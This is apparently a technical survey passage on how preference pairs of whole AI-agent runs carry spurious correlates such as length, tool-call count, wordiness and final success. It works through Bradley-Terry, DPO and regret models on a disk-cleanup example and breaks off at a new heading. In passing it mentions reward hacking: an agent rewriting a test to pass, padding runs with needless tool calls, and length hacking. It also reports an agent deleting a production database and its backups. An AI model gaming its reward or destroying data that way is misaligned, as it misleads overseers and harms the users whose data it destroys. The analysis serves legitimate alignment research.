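# Spurious correlates in preference pairs of whole agent runs

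## Preference pairs of whole agent runs and what differs within them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, usually with software tools, and reading the results. To train and test agents, developers often compare two complete attempts at the same task and mark one as better. They use many of these judgments to adjust the agent or to build an automatic scorer for it. Each judgment covers a whole attempt, and two attempts at the same task usually differ in more than one way. The better one may also be shorter, use fewer tools or contain less text. A model that learns from these judgments can pick up one of these other differences instead of the one the developers cared about.

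A run, or trajectory, is the full record of an attempt. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) represent a run as alternating states and actions. The first state holds the instructions. After the agent acts and the environment replies, the next state is the old one with the action and reply added at the end. A step is one action together with its reply. A tool call is an action that invokes an outside program, such as a search, a shell command or a file edit. In Plan-RewardBench, a collection of tool-using runs that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, runs range from 2 to 64 turns, with a mean of 10.6.

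A preference pair consists of two runs at the same task, one with the label "chosen" and the other with the label "rejected".

### How developers collect and use pairs

The simplest source of pairs is the agent itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common method in which the current agent attempts each task several times and each run is scored by executing it. The highest-scoring run becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring run the rejected one. The agent is trained on these pairs, and the process repeats with the improved agent.

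Other developers pair an expert's run with one of the agent's own. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, pair expert runs with the agent's failures and discard a pair if both runs succeed. *FinTrace* (2026), on financial research tasks, compares a reference run with a run by the agent in training and keeps the pair only if a model judge prefers the reference. A third approach pairs runs from many different models. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, had 27 models attempt all 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools, which gave 3,888 runs. Two evaluator models scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness, and two runs at the same task could form a pair if their scores differed by at least 2 points.

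The label may come from a program that checks the result, from people, or from a judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare runs. Wang and colleagues had three judges score each run, took the median, and sent large disagreements for further review. Two human annotators then compared the runs in a sample of 291 pairs. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusals of unsafe requests.

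Pairs have three main uses. They can train a reward model, which gives any run a score, or train the agent itself by direct preference optimization (DPO). They can also test a judge, whose accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the chosen run. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

Both kinds of training usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every candidate a hidden score and lets the probability of preferring one candidate depend only on the difference in scores. For runs it reads

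$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,\tau_1) - r(x,\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the task, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two runs at it, and $\succ$ means "wins against". The score $r(x,\tau)$ is a single number for the whole run, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a score lead of 2 gives about 88%. To train a reward model, developers use a neural network for $r$ and adjust it to make the labels in the data as probable as possible.

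DPO does without the separate network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the aim of raising the score while keeping the model close to a fixed reference copy. They show that the best model for this aim determines the score, up to a term that depends on the task alone. The term cancels when both candidates answer the same task, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for scores:

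$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tau^{w},\tau^{l})\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^{w}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^{w}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^{l}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^{l}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In each pair, $\tau^{w}$ is the chosen ("winning") run and $\tau^{l}$ is the rejected ("losing") one. $\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$ is the probability that the agent in training, with weights $\theta$, produces the run, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference copy. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the agent near the reference; Plaut used 0.05 and 0.1. Training lowers this loss by making the chosen run more likely and the rejected run less likely, each relative to the reference.

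Rafailov and colleagues intended the loss for single replies to a prompt. Song and colleagues were early in applying it to whole runs, where $\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of all the agent's actions, each given the record so far. The product leaves out the environment's replies because the agent did not write them. The logarithm turns the product into a sum over steps, so the loss depends directly on the length of a run.

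Both formulas take only the two runs and which of them won as inputs, so they leave out the reason for the label. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* that every action in a run then receives the same supervision, whatever it contributed. This is a drawback because a failed run is usually mostly correct, with one bad step, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). A single label on a whole run doesn't solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame.

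### One label, many rules

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space on a server. The developers want to teach the agent one habit, checking that a backup exists before deleting anything. In their training pair, the chosen run checks for a backup, takes 12 steps and succeeds. The rejected run does not check, takes 30 steps and fails.

The request resembles one in ToolEmu, in which a user writes that the disk is almost full and asks for as much space as possible. Plaut notes that the agent has to infer that important files should stay. Outside such tests, an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production database along with its backups, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

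The intended distinction is the difference the developers mean to teach, which here is whether the agent checks. But a run of thirty steps will normally also have more tool calls and more text than a run of twelve, so at least five simple rules explain the label equally well. These rules would not all give the same label to a new pair in which run A checks for a backup and frees the space in 20 steps, while run B deletes files at once and frees the space in 4.

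| Rule | Training pair | New pair |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a backup before deleting | picks the chosen run | prefers A |
| Take fewer steps | picks the chosen run | prefers B |
| Make fewer tool calls | picks the chosen run | prefers B |
| Write less | picks the chosen run | prefers B |
| Succeed at the task | picks the chosen run | no preference |

Rules that combine these features also fit the training pair. Take three yes-or-no features: the run checked, the run was short, the run succeeded. They allow eight kinds of run, and a rule labels each kind good or bad. The training pair settles the labels of two kinds and leaves six open, so $2^6 = 64$ rules remain, one of which is "good if it checked". Adding tool calls and wordiness as features raises the number above a billion. Some of the remaining rules are perverse. For example, a score that adds a point each for success and brevity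 but subtracts one for checking still puts the chosen run ahead, 1 to 0.

More pairs rule out more of the candidate rules only if they combine the features in new ways. Ten thousand pairs with the same pattern leave the same 64 rules. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the general condition for language-model replies, which is that every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing in the data. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a lot of data. They study chat, but their argument concerns features of text in general and should carry over to runs.

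A fixed training set doesn't determine which rule a model learns. Infinitely many functions fit it, and developers have limited control over which one the training algorithm finds, as Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace many failures of deep learning to a single problem, shortcut learning. For agents, a shortcut is a rule such as "fewer actions is better" that a model has learned from an accompanying feature.

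### When a correlate is spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if no causation lies behind it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as an apparent relation between two variables that is due to coincidence or an outside variable. This definition fits preference pairs poorly. If a program marks the successful run as chosen, success directly causes the label, so the correlation between them isn't spurious in this sense. But an agent that has learned only to succeed still hasn't learned the habit of checking for a backup.

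Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers seldom rely on the causal definition anyway. They judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it does harm. Whether a correlation is a problem therefore depends on what the developer intended, and a definition for preference pairs has to include that intention. Given a set of pairs and an intended distinction, a feature is a spurious correlate if it meets two conditions:

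1. Across the pairs, knowing which run has more of the feature makes it possible to guess the chosen run more often than chance.
2. Between two runs that are equal in the intended distinction and differ in the feature, the developers would have no reason to prefer either.

Anyone with the data can check condition 1. Condition 2 is the more important test, and checking it requires a statement of what the label was meant to measure.

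Suppose two runs both check for a backup and free the space, one in 12 steps and the other in 30. If the developers are teaching care, they have no reason to prefer the shorter run, and length is spurious. This is true even though care affects length, since checking adds a step or two that nobody wants for their own sake. Length is not spurious if the developers are teaching the model to be efficient when runs are otherwise equally good.

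Published methods fall on both sides. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning for embodied agents, correctness and solution quality determine which run wins, and length plays no part. Truong and colleagues do want brevity. They score each run as

$$S = R - 0.05\,\frac{U}{U_{\max}} - 0.05\,\frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $U$ is the number of tool calls, $T$ is the length, and the maxima are the largest values among the runs sampled for that question. The penalties add up to at most 0.1, so a correct run always outranks an incorrect one. Among runs that are all correct, calls and length decide, as intended. The formula as written would also pick a winner among runs that all fail, namely the one that failed with the fewest calls and steps, and it is harder to see what that pair is supposed to teach.

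### Why four features tend to accompany the label

Length often correlates with failure because an agent that solves the task stops, while one that is stuck may continue until it reaches a limit. Plaut cut runs off at 8,000 tokens (word fragments), reasoning that progress had stalled by then. When stalled runs are rejected, the chosen runs tend to be shorter. Careful work has the opposite effect, because looking before acting adds steps. Refusals are short, and in Wang and colleagues' refusal pairs the chosen side averages 1,219 tokens against 2,233 for the rejected side, even though the selection took length into account. Whether the better run is shorter or longer therefore depends on the task and on where the runs came from.

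The number of tool calls usually rises with the number of steps, but the two are separate features because an agent can reason at length without calling a tool. Finding out whether an action is safe generally requires calls. In Plaut's summary of typical scores, runs that gather information with tools and then act receive full marks for both safety and helpfulness. Bad runs also accumulate calls through repeated attempts and redundant lookups, which are among the main flaws of the rejected planning runs in Plan-RewardBench. Labellers can also favour tool use itself. Wang and colleagues saw judges prefer agents that made needless calls over agents that answered directly.

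Wordiness, the amount of text per step, depends less on the task than on who wrote the run. *FinTrace* is the extreme case. Its chosen run is always the reference and its rejected run is always the agent's own, so any habit of phrasing that distinguishes the two sources correlates with the label in every pair. Its filter discards pairs in which the reference ties or loses. This is meant to clean the signal, but it removes exactly the pairs that would have broken the correlation. Plaut's pool may have a milder form of the problem. By one evaluator's scores, no open-weight model exceeded 1.80 for safety, while the GPT-5 family scored between 2.24 and 2.62. The safe runs in the pairs therefore probably come disproportionately from that family and carry its style, although Plaut did not measure this. Sampling both runs from one agent avoids most of the problem.

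Final success is the feature most closely correlated with the label, because in many data sets it is the label. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which the only training signal is a pass or a fail that the environment returns at the end of the run. A pass reveals little about how the agent got there. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeBranch* that task success is a property of the whole run while safety depends on a few steps, so a run can complete the task and still break a safety rule. Song and colleagues discard pairs in which both runs succeed, which makes it harder to teach an agent to be careful, because those are the pairs that hold success constant. The association is avoidable, however. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness,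 and in the resulting pairs the safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated, with one accounting for about 1% of the variation in the other.

### Label noise and reward hacking

Label noise means labels that are wrong by chance, as when a tired annotator picks the careless run. These errors fall in both directions, so they average out over more pairs. A spurious correlate can exist even when the label is right, as in the disk-space pair, and more pairs of the same kind do not help. In experiments with simulated robot arms, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that standard methods improved little with more comparisons and soon reached a ceiling, which it attributes to the extra data reinforcing their reliance on spurious features. A judge that consistently prefers long runs is an in-between case. Some of its labels are wrong, but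 they are wrong in the same direction, so the judge creates a correlate that was not in the runs themselves.

Reward hacking is the pursuit of a high score by means the designers would reject. It can be deliberate, as when an agent's reasoning shows that it is rewriting a test in order to pass it. A shortcut involves no such reasoning. A reward model can learn one from a fixed set of pairs before any agent has tried to raise its score, and an agent can later exploit it. Wang and colleagues warn that if a scorer treats more tool use as more help, agents can pad their runs with irrelevant calls. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes "length hacking" in chat models to a biased reward model combined with too weak a constraint on how far the trained model may drift from its reference model. An agent that deletes files immediately because the chosen runs in its training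 pairs were short is not reward hacking, and its behaviour is consistent with every label it received.

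## What the mathematics predicts when one label covers a whole run

Many rules fit the disk-space pair, and which one a model learns depends on how it computes a score and how training adjusts that score. In simple cases the result can be worked out by hand. In the training pair, a careful 12-step run is preferred to a careless 30-step one.

### A constant added to every step

Many models of preference build a run's score from its steps. If the step with state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ earns a reward $g(s_t,a_t)$, a run of $T$ steps scores

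$$r(x,\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(s_t,a_t)$$

Now add the same number $c$ to the reward of every step. The run's score changes by $cT$. In the Bradley-Terry model the difference in scores equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. The log-odds that run 1 beats run 2 therefore change by

$$c\,(T_1-T_2)$$

If $c=-0.1$, a small penalty per step, the difference in length changes the log-odds for the training pair by $-0.1\times(12-30)=1.8$. The 12-step run therefore wins with probability $\sigma(1.8)=0.86$ on length alone. In the new pair, the careful run A takes 20 steps and the careless run B takes 4, so the change is $-1.6$ and A wins with probability 0.17. Against a careless run of 6 steps, A would win with probability 0.20. A has an even chance against the 4-step run only if the model assigns the check a reward of 1.6, which offsets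 the penalty for 16 steps.

A length penalty of this size doesn't require extreme data. If 12-step runs beat 30-step runs in 86% of comparisons and length is the only feature in the model, the best-fitting value is $c=-0.1$. If the shorter run wins every time, the fit keeps improving as $c$ falls, so no finite value is best.

Developers could compare only runs of equal length, so that $c$ drops out of every comparison. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the labels then contain no information about $c$, even though $c$ can change which behaviour is best. In their example, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If it gained 1 point per step instead, its best plan would be never to reach the goal. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best when every run from a given state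 has the same length, but a language-model agent usually decides when to stop. Pairs matched on length therefore don't teach a preference for short runs, but they leave $c$ at whatever value the training procedure happens to give it.

A reward model that reads a whole transcript and outputs one number does not sum over steps, so its score has no automatic term $cT$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training supervises only differences between scores, so a constant that depends only on the task has no effect. The network can still infer the length from the text and use it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that Bradley-Terry reward models that do no explicit reasoning tend to capture surface-level correlations with the label, and length is a surface-level feature.

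DPO scores a run by summing $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over its actions. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that this quantity is negative on average for actions drawn from the reference model, once the agent in training has moved away from it. The average is $-\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' action probabilities differ. With $\beta=0.1$ and a divergence of 1 per action, each step lowers the score by 0.1 on average, the same amount as in the example. This average is over all the runs the reference model would produce, and the average in a given data set can differ. In the paper's tests on short summaries, the scores of chosen and rejected summaries both fell if the model had first been fine-tuned on example summaries, although the gap between them grew. Without that fine-tuning, the scores of the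 chosen summaries stayed above zero.

### Two features that move together

Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* puts it. The simplest version has two features, whether the run checked for a backup (1 or 0) and how many steps it took. For the training pair, the chosen run minus the rejected run gives the feature difference $d=(1,-18)$. With weights $w=(w_{\text{check}},w_{\text{steps}})$, the lead in score, or margin, is

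$$w\cdot d = w_{\text{check}}-18\,w_{\text{steps}}$$

Weights of $(1.8,\,0)$ and $(0,\,-0.1)$ both give a margin of 1.8 and assign the chosen run a probability of 0.86, so they fit the training pair equally well. In the new pair, the first weights give run A a probability of 0.86 and the second give it 0.17.

Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, settles on a particular mixture. Its update for one pair, with step size $\eta$, is

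$$w \leftarrow w+\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot d)\big)\,d$$

If the weights start at zero, every update is a multiple of $d$, so the weights have the form $k(1,-18)$ for some positive $k$. The margin is then $k(1^2+18^2)=325k$. Checking contributes $k$ and length $324k$, so length supplies 324/325 of the margin, or 99.7%. When the model gives the chosen run a probability of 95%, $k$ is about 0.009. The feature difference in the new pair is $(1,16)$, so A's lead is $k(1-18\times16)=-287k$, or about $-2.6$. The model therefore gives the careful run a probability of 0.07.

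Length dominates because each feature's contribution to the margin grows with the square of its difference. A large difference produces a large weight, which then multiplies that same difference. The result therefore depends heavily on the unit used to count steps. Length supplies 76% of the margin if the developers count steps in tens, but 3% if they count in hundreds. With any unit above about 17 steps, the same procedure ranks the careful run higher in the new pair, even though the task and the labels are unchanged.

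In a linear model, a developer can rescale the step count by changing its units. The nearest counterpart to that scale in a neural network is how strongly a feature affects the network's internal signals early in training. Length leaves traces throughout a transcript, while a backup check may be one tool call among dozens, so the network probably learns to use length sooner. This reasoning is an analogy with the linear case, and the size of the effect in a real reward model has to be measured.

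More pairs with the same feature difference make $k$ grow faster and leave the proportions as they were. A pair with a different combination of features has a much larger effect. Suppose the developers add the new pair to the training set, with the careful run as the chosen one. A linear rule that ranks both pairs correctly must satisfy

$$w_{\text{check}}>18\,w_{\text{steps}} \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{check}}>-16\,w_{\text{steps}}$$

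If the rule favours short runs, it must give one check more weight than the penalty for 16 steps. A pair of equally long runs, with difference $(1,0)$, is less informative because it raises the weight on checking without changing the weight on steps.

Rare counterexamples correct the weights slowly, however. If 95 of 100 pairs have the difference $(1,-18)$ and 5 have $(1,16)$, the first update over all 100 points in the direction $(100,-1630)$, so steps still dominate. The 5 pairs can correct the weights only when the model ranks the other 95 confidently enough for their updates to shrink. If training stops early, the shortcut may remain even though the data contain the evidence against it.

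### Credit for individual steps in DPO

DPO doesn't begin with a list of features. It changes the probabilities of actions, and one label has to serve for all the actions in both runs. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)\right]$$

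Here $\Delta$ is the chosen run's current lead in score, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected runs. The factor in front of the bracket applies to every action. At the start of training the agent is identical to its reference copy, so $\Delta=0$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the factor is 0.05. Training pushes each of the 12 actions in the chosen run up with weight 0.05 and each of the 30 actions in the rejected run down with the same weight. If 27 of those 30 are sensible, such as looking up disk usage or listing large files, they are still pushed down with the same weight as the 3 mistakes.

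*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to training on whole dialogues. The problem also arises outside DPO, in reinforcement learning from a single final reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) notes that dozens of correct actions after a wrong tool call at turn 3 can receive the same penalty as the call itself. Runs in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns, so training can penalise many correct actions.

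Actions with equal weights can still change by different amounts, because the direct push on an action's score inside the network is proportional to one minus the action's probability. An action the agent takes 99% of the time receives a fiftieth of the push on an action it takes half the time. Training on a rejected run therefore does fairly little to weaken the settled habits in it, but can weaken a good habit that the agent has only half acquired, such as checking for a backup, much more.

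A longer reply adds more terms to the gradient. Working on chat models, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that a chosen reply much longer than the rejected one gets an inflated reward and contributes too much to training. But an inflated lead $\Delta$ also shrinks the common factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$, so the net effect depends on whether the extra terms outweigh the smaller factor.

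Some of the unwanted pushes cancel. If both runs begin by looking up disk usage, the same action in the same state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two terms cancel exactly. After the runs diverge, their states no longer match, because each state contains the whole record so far. Cancellation is then approximate and depends on how similarly the network treats similar situations.

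Variation across pairs can also separate good steps from bad ones. If an action is equally common in chosen and rejected runs, the upward and downward pushes roughly balance. If it is more common in chosen runs, training makes it more likely. This is a statistical form of credit assignment that needs no step labels. But when long runs tend to be rejected, training discourages whatever they contain more of, even if it is harmless. Suppose the agent lists a directory at every sixth step, which is twice in the 12-step run and five times in the 30-step run. If the network treats these occurrences alike, the net weight is $0.05\times(2-5)=-0.15$. The agent learns to list directories less often, although listing did no harm.

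Records of runs may also fail to show whether a step helped or hurt, as Zhang proves. In a version of the proof for the disk-space task, the server is in one of two hidden conditions with equal probability. The agent always checks for a backup in the first condition and never in the second, and every run succeeds. The logs would be the same whether checking was essential in the first condition and harmless in the second, which makes its average effect on success $+1/2$, or unnecessary in the first and fatal in the second, which makes the effect $-1/2$. Restoring the exact state before the step and trying both actions from there would give an unbiased estimate of the difference.

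A more ambitious defence of DPO concerns what its probabilities mean. Credit for the parts of a response is only implicit in DPO, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues make it explicit. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the total future reward that the best agent can expect from it, after the penalty for departing from the reference. They show that the best agent $\pi^*$ satisfies

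$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the reward for the action plus the change the action makes to future prospects. This sum is a natural measure of the action's credit. A model trained with DPO can therefore represent any step-by-step reward compatible with the Bradley-Terry model.

They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and planted two errors in it, a wrong salary and a wrong level of seniority. The model's scores for individual tokens changed mainly at the wrong words. Labels on whole replies can evidently yield some credit for parts. But the test was qualitative and used short summaries, with no tools and no environment. DPO can also represent the right credit without learning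 it, and the authors note that learning it depends on the training data. DPO can represent a reward of $-0.1$ for every step equally well.

### The normalising constant in runs of unequal length

The task-dependent term that cancels in the derivation of DPO comes from a normalising constant, usually written $Z$, which makes the agent's probabilities add up to one. Shi and colleagues argue that the cancellation fails for runs because each state has its own constant and two runs pass through different states.

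Their method, direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), changes what training holds fixed. Ordinary DPO keeps the agent's action probabilities close to the reference. DMPO instead keeps its occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$ close, which is how often the agent finds itself in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Later steps count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ (the discount) per step. Since one distribution now covers all states and actions, a single constant normalises it:

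$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z$$

The constant is now the same everywhere, but it occurs once per step. Adding up the discounted rewards of a run with $T$ steps gives

$$\beta\log Z\,\big(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\big)=\beta\log Z\;\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the fraction is 7.18 for 12 steps and 9.58 for 30. Subtracting the longer run from the shorter one leaves $-2.40\,\beta\log Z$, or $-18\,\beta\log Z$ without discounting. This is the per-step constant again, with $c=\beta\log Z$.

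Shi and colleagues remove it by dividing each run's sum by that run's own fraction. Each run then contributes exactly $\beta\log Z$, and the two contributions cancel. To obtain a loss they can compute, they write the occupancy measure as a product of action probabilities. The term for any step contains the probabilities of all actions up to that point, so early actions enter many times. Collecting the terms, with steps numbered from 0, gives

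$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}\right)$$

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

One might expect these weights to add up to the same total for every run, but they don't. Their sum is

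$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{T\gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T}$$

| Loss | Total weight, 12 steps | Total weight, 30 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 12 | 30 | 2.5 |
| DMPO, discount 0.99 | 6.4 | 14.7 | 2.3 |
| DMPO, discount 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| DMPO, discount 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The normalisation removes $Z$ but only reduces the inequality between long and short runs, and barely does so when the discount is near 1. A strong discount evens out the totals by giving later steps little weight. At 0.5, the first two actions have three quarters of the weight. At 0.9, the first action of the 30-step run has weight 1 and the last has weight 0.005, so a careless deletion at the end of a long run would hardly count. The weights depend only on when an action happened, whatever it did. DMPO beat DPO in most of Shi and colleagues' tests, but an advantage could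 come from the emphasis on early steps as well as from the cancellation of $Z$.

Ma and colleagues object that the derivation counts the discount twice, since the occupancy measure already includes it, and that dividing by length is a heuristic without a proof. The first objection seems debatable. Averaging rewards over a discounted occupancy measure is the same, up to a constant factor, as taking the expected discounted sum over a run, so it is reasonable to discount the rewards inside a run as well. The objection about length is stronger. Dividing by a function of length changes the assumption about how the labels arise, from a comparison of totals to a comparison of weighted averages, and the only reason Shi and colleagues give is that it makes $Z$ disappear. Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing segments of equal length. Shi and colleagues call their loss an approximation,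 since a state contains the whole history and the ideal occupancy measure may be unattainable.

It is not clear that ordinary DPO needed the repair. Adding up the value equation of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues over a run gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)$$

The values of the intermediate states cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. A finished run has no future reward, so $V^*(s_T)=0$. Only the value of the starting state remains, and it is the same for two runs at the same task, whatever their lengths. The state-dependent constants that motivated DMPO are these state values in another form.

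This argument assumes that each action fully determines the next state. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) show that when the environment's replies are partly random, a term remains that measures luck. It sums, over the steps, the value of the state that followed minus the value the agent could have expected. The term is zero for an agent that solves mathematics problems with a code interpreter, because the code determines the output. It is not zero when an agent talks to a person or another model, and the ordinary loss is then biased.

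With probability at least 0.9, the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the replies. If each reply shifts the value with a standard deviation of 0.2, this limit is 2.7 for a 12-step run, which has 11 replies between its actions, and 4.3 for a 30-step run. Luck can therefore have a larger effect on longer runs, and labeling runs by success favors those that were lucky.

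Correct cancellation doesn't protect against a spurious correlate, because these derivations concern which loss recovers the reward behind the labels. If the labels favour short runs, a perfect loss will recover a reward that favours short runs. In *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, Malladi (2024) gives an argument for length normalisation that does address biased labels in chat. If a judge's score equals a reply's length times its true quality per token, dividing the score by length recovers the quality. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and says it works backwards from the desired result. Its assumption also fits agents poorly when the long runs are the ones that fail.

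Plain averaging over steps would cancel the constant $c$ when two runs are compared, because $cT/T=c$ for both. But length would still affect the comparison, because the same useful action adds less to the average of a longer run. A backup check worth 2 points adds 0.17 to the average of a 12-step run and 0.07 to that of a 30-step run.

### Total reward or regret

Summing step rewards also presupposes something about the people or programs that supply the labels, namely that they prefer the run with the larger total. Knox and colleagues call this total the partial return, and they propose regret as an alternative. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward to be expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The regret of a run is

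$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

and the run with less regret is more likely to win:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2)-\text{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$$

In this model, the values include no penalty for departing from a reference. The best available action adds nothing to regret, and a worse action adds the difference between its value and the best action's value.

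For many pairs of whole runs, the regret model makes the same predictions as the total-reward model. It therefore does not remove length bias in those pairs, even though twenty good steps have zero regret just as four do. Knox and colleagues note that the two models give identical probabilities if both runs start in the same state, the environment is deterministic, and both runs continue to their end. The intermediate values cancel again, and regret reduces to the value of the starting state minus the total reward. If the reward includes a penalty of 0.1 per step, a careful run of 20 steps needs enough other reward to offset a total penalty of 2 under either model.

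The partial-return and regret models differ when outcomes depend on chance. Say freeing the disk space is worth 5 points, and a backup check takes away 0.1 points but removes all risk. Deleting without the check succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise destroys data, for a score of −100. The careful choice is worth 4.9 and the careless one averages $0.9\times5-0.1\times100=-5.5$, but a lucky careless run still scores 5. Under partial return, the careful run is preferred to the lucky one with probability 0.48. Under regret, the careless choice has a shortfall of 10.4, so the careful run is preferred almost every time. A label that records only final success works like partial return here and doesn't reward avoiding a risk that didn't materialise.

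Partial return and regret also differ when a run is cut off before it finishes, as happens when developers limit its length. Suppose success adds 5 to a run's total and each step subtracts 0.1. A successful 12-step run totals 3.8, and a run cut off after 30 steps totals $-3$. Partial return uses only these totals, so the gap is 6.8 even if the longer run had nearly succeeded. Regret also counts the value of the state where the run stopped. If a good agent could have finished the job from there in 5 more steps, that state is worth 4.5. The gap then shrinks to 2.3, and the shorter run's chance of being preferred falls from 99.9% to 91%.

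Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or partial return better describes people's preferences. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short stretches of a delivery van's route on a grid, and measured how well each model predicted the choices. Regret scored 0.57, partial return 0.62, and guessing 0.69, where lower is better. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to favour the stretch that improved the van's position more, so they seem to consider more than the total. The experiment didn't test the effects of unequal length or luck, because the two stretches in each pair were equally long and the van's movements were deterministic.

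The regret model also assumes that labellers can recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when labellers lack expertise. Someone reading a 60-step debugging session may have little to judge it by except whether the tests passed at the end. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and the design of the labelling interface influence which they judge. If so, developers who want to teach an agent to check for backups could ask labellers to ignore how each run turned out.

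## Measurements of agent logs: length, tool use and success

Logs of past runs can show, before any training, whether chosen runs tend to be longer or shorter than rejected ones, and so whether a model that learned length as a shortcut would favor longer or shorter runs. Most of the evidence is about coding agents, because public benchmarks keep their logs and use test suites to check whether each run succeeded.

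### Length and failure in coding agents

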